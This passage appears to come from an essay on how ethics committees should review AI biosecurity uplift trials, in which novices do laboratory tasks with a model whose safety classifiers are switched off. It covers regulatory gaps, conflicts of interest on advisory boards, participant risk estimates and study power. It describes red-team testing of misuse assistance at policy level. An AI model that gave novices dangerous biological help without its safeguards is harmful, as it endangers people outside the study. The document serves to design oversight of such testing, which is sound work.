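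The rule probably excludes less than it seems to. "Knowledge gained in the research" most naturally means the findings, so it doesn't clearly cover a skill that a participant picks up during the study, and it certainly doesn't cover an infection that escapes from the laboratory. The regulation leaves a larger gap elsewhere, because it directs boards to minimise and justify risks to "subjects" and barely mentions anyone else. Under the University of Oregon's guidance, researchers should also consider consequences for people outside the study.

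| Harm | Do federal rules put it before the ethics board? | Who else could review it |
|---|---|---|
| A participant is injured | Yes | Biosafety committee |
| An accident infects someone outside | Not clearly | Biosafety committee |
| A participant misuses what she learned | Not clearly | Security reviewers |
| A stranger misuses the published findings | No | Advisory board |

Biosafety committees examine organisms, equipment and containment. American institutions must have one if they receive federal health research money for work with engineered genetic material, and Hong and colleagues had one too. These committees are well placed to prevent accidents, but they have much less to contribute when the organisms are harmless and the danger comes from what people learn.

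Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the study's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorised publication. This covers part of the gap, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends a similar board for any study with sensitive results. But two funders each had a representative on Hong's board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models under test. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. Even so, the people who decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish shouldn't include anyone whose employer might find it embarrassing. Hong and colleagues also don't say whether the board could have stopped the study before participants learned anything.

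So there may be nobody who both reviews the largest risk of a misuse study and has the power to refuse the study. This is most likely when a company pays for its own planning exercise. The Common Rule doesn't apply, there are no organisms for a biosafety committee to inspect, and the company can choose whether to appoint an advisory board and who sits on it. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that research without federal funding may not need formal review, and recommend getting it anyway.

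An ethics committee can close much of the gap without judging long-range effects itself by making its approval conditional on a written decision from independent security reviewers, just as it might ask for a biosafety committee's approval. The Common Rule allows this, since an institution's officials may reject a study that its ethics board has approved. The reviewers should see the protocol before recruitment starts and have the power to halt the work. Nobody from the developer or a funder should have a vote. A committee outside the federal rules isn't bound by the instruction about long-range effects and could include them in its risk assessment.

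### A verdict on a study like Hong's

Suppose a developer wants to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with a current model. It will recruit 153 novices to work for 156 hours each in a level 2 laboratory with harmless organisms, and it will switch off the model's safety classifiers.

The committee can start with the rates for workers and convert them to 156 hours using the method in the section on dangerous occupations. It can use the rate for all American workers for death and the higher of the two British rates for infection. It can estimate serious injuries by assuming that one recordable injury in ten is serious. Novices are more likely to be hurt than trained staff, but nobody has published a rate for them, so the last column shows each figure multiplied by ten.

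| Harm | Yearly rate per 100,000 workers | Per 100,000 over 156 hours | Ten times that, for novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Laboratory infection | 82.7 | 6.5 | 65 |
| Serious injury | 240 | 19 | 187 |

The risk of death is about 3 in 100,000, below the ceiling of 10 in 100,000. The combined risk of all harms is about 0.25%, even if every infection is serious, which is below the limit of 1%. The multiplier of ten is a guess, but it would have to be nearly 40 before the study reached either limit. The participants' risk is therefore acceptable, provided the researchers have checked that likely mistakes are harmless too.

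A risk to participants ten times that faced by the laboratory's own staff isn't justified just because it is below the ceiling. The committee should treat the staff's risk as a target and require that participants get the same protections as staff, including supervision, protective equipment and cover for injuries.

If each of 153 participants faces a 0.25% risk of serious harm, the expected number of serious harms is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about one in three. To justify that risk at the stricter ratio of 100:1, the study would have to avert about 39 comparable harms. A study that led a developer to fix a dangerous model could easily avert that many, and Gupta and colleagues' exercise did lead to changes before release. The sponsor should state in advance which results would lead it to delay the model or add safeguards.

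A finding of no uplift is less useful than a finding of uplift. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out that a study has to pick one route to a harmful goal, so a null result doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Hong and colleagues' trial was also too small. So few participants succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the Los Alamos study, most people could do the task without AI, which left little room for uplift to show. The committee should require a pilot to check the task's difficulty before the sponsor exposes 150 people to a study that can't detect uplift.

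The pilot can also be the first safety stage. Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 participants in one batch and ended follow-up on the last day of the trial. A repeat should enrol people in stages, as described earlier, with reviewers checking the accident log before each new group starts. Staff should record every injury, spill and near miss. That would add little work, since Hong and colleagues already asked participants about their effort and frustration every day. Researchers should also contact everyone a month after the trial ends, including those who quit, because 25 people in the original trial left early or missed too many sessions. The sponsor should publish the accident record so that later committees can combine it with others.

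On those conditions, the committee should approve the laboratory work in stages. It should withhold final approval until independent security reviewers have examined the unfiltered model's output on these tasks. If the reviewers find that the output gives novices dangerous help not available from a textbook or an ordinary course, the researchers should restore the filters for that material, split the tasks between participants, or not run the study.

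The committee should be stricter if the developer proposes a planning exercise about real weapons instead. The participants would be physically safer, and the study would probably stay within both limits. But they would learn more that could be used to hurt other people, and their consent doesn't make that acceptable. The committee should refuse the study unless the security reviewers have approved the scenarios, the vetting and the storage of the plans, and the developer has shown that testing the model without novices wouldn't be enough to decide on its safeguards.
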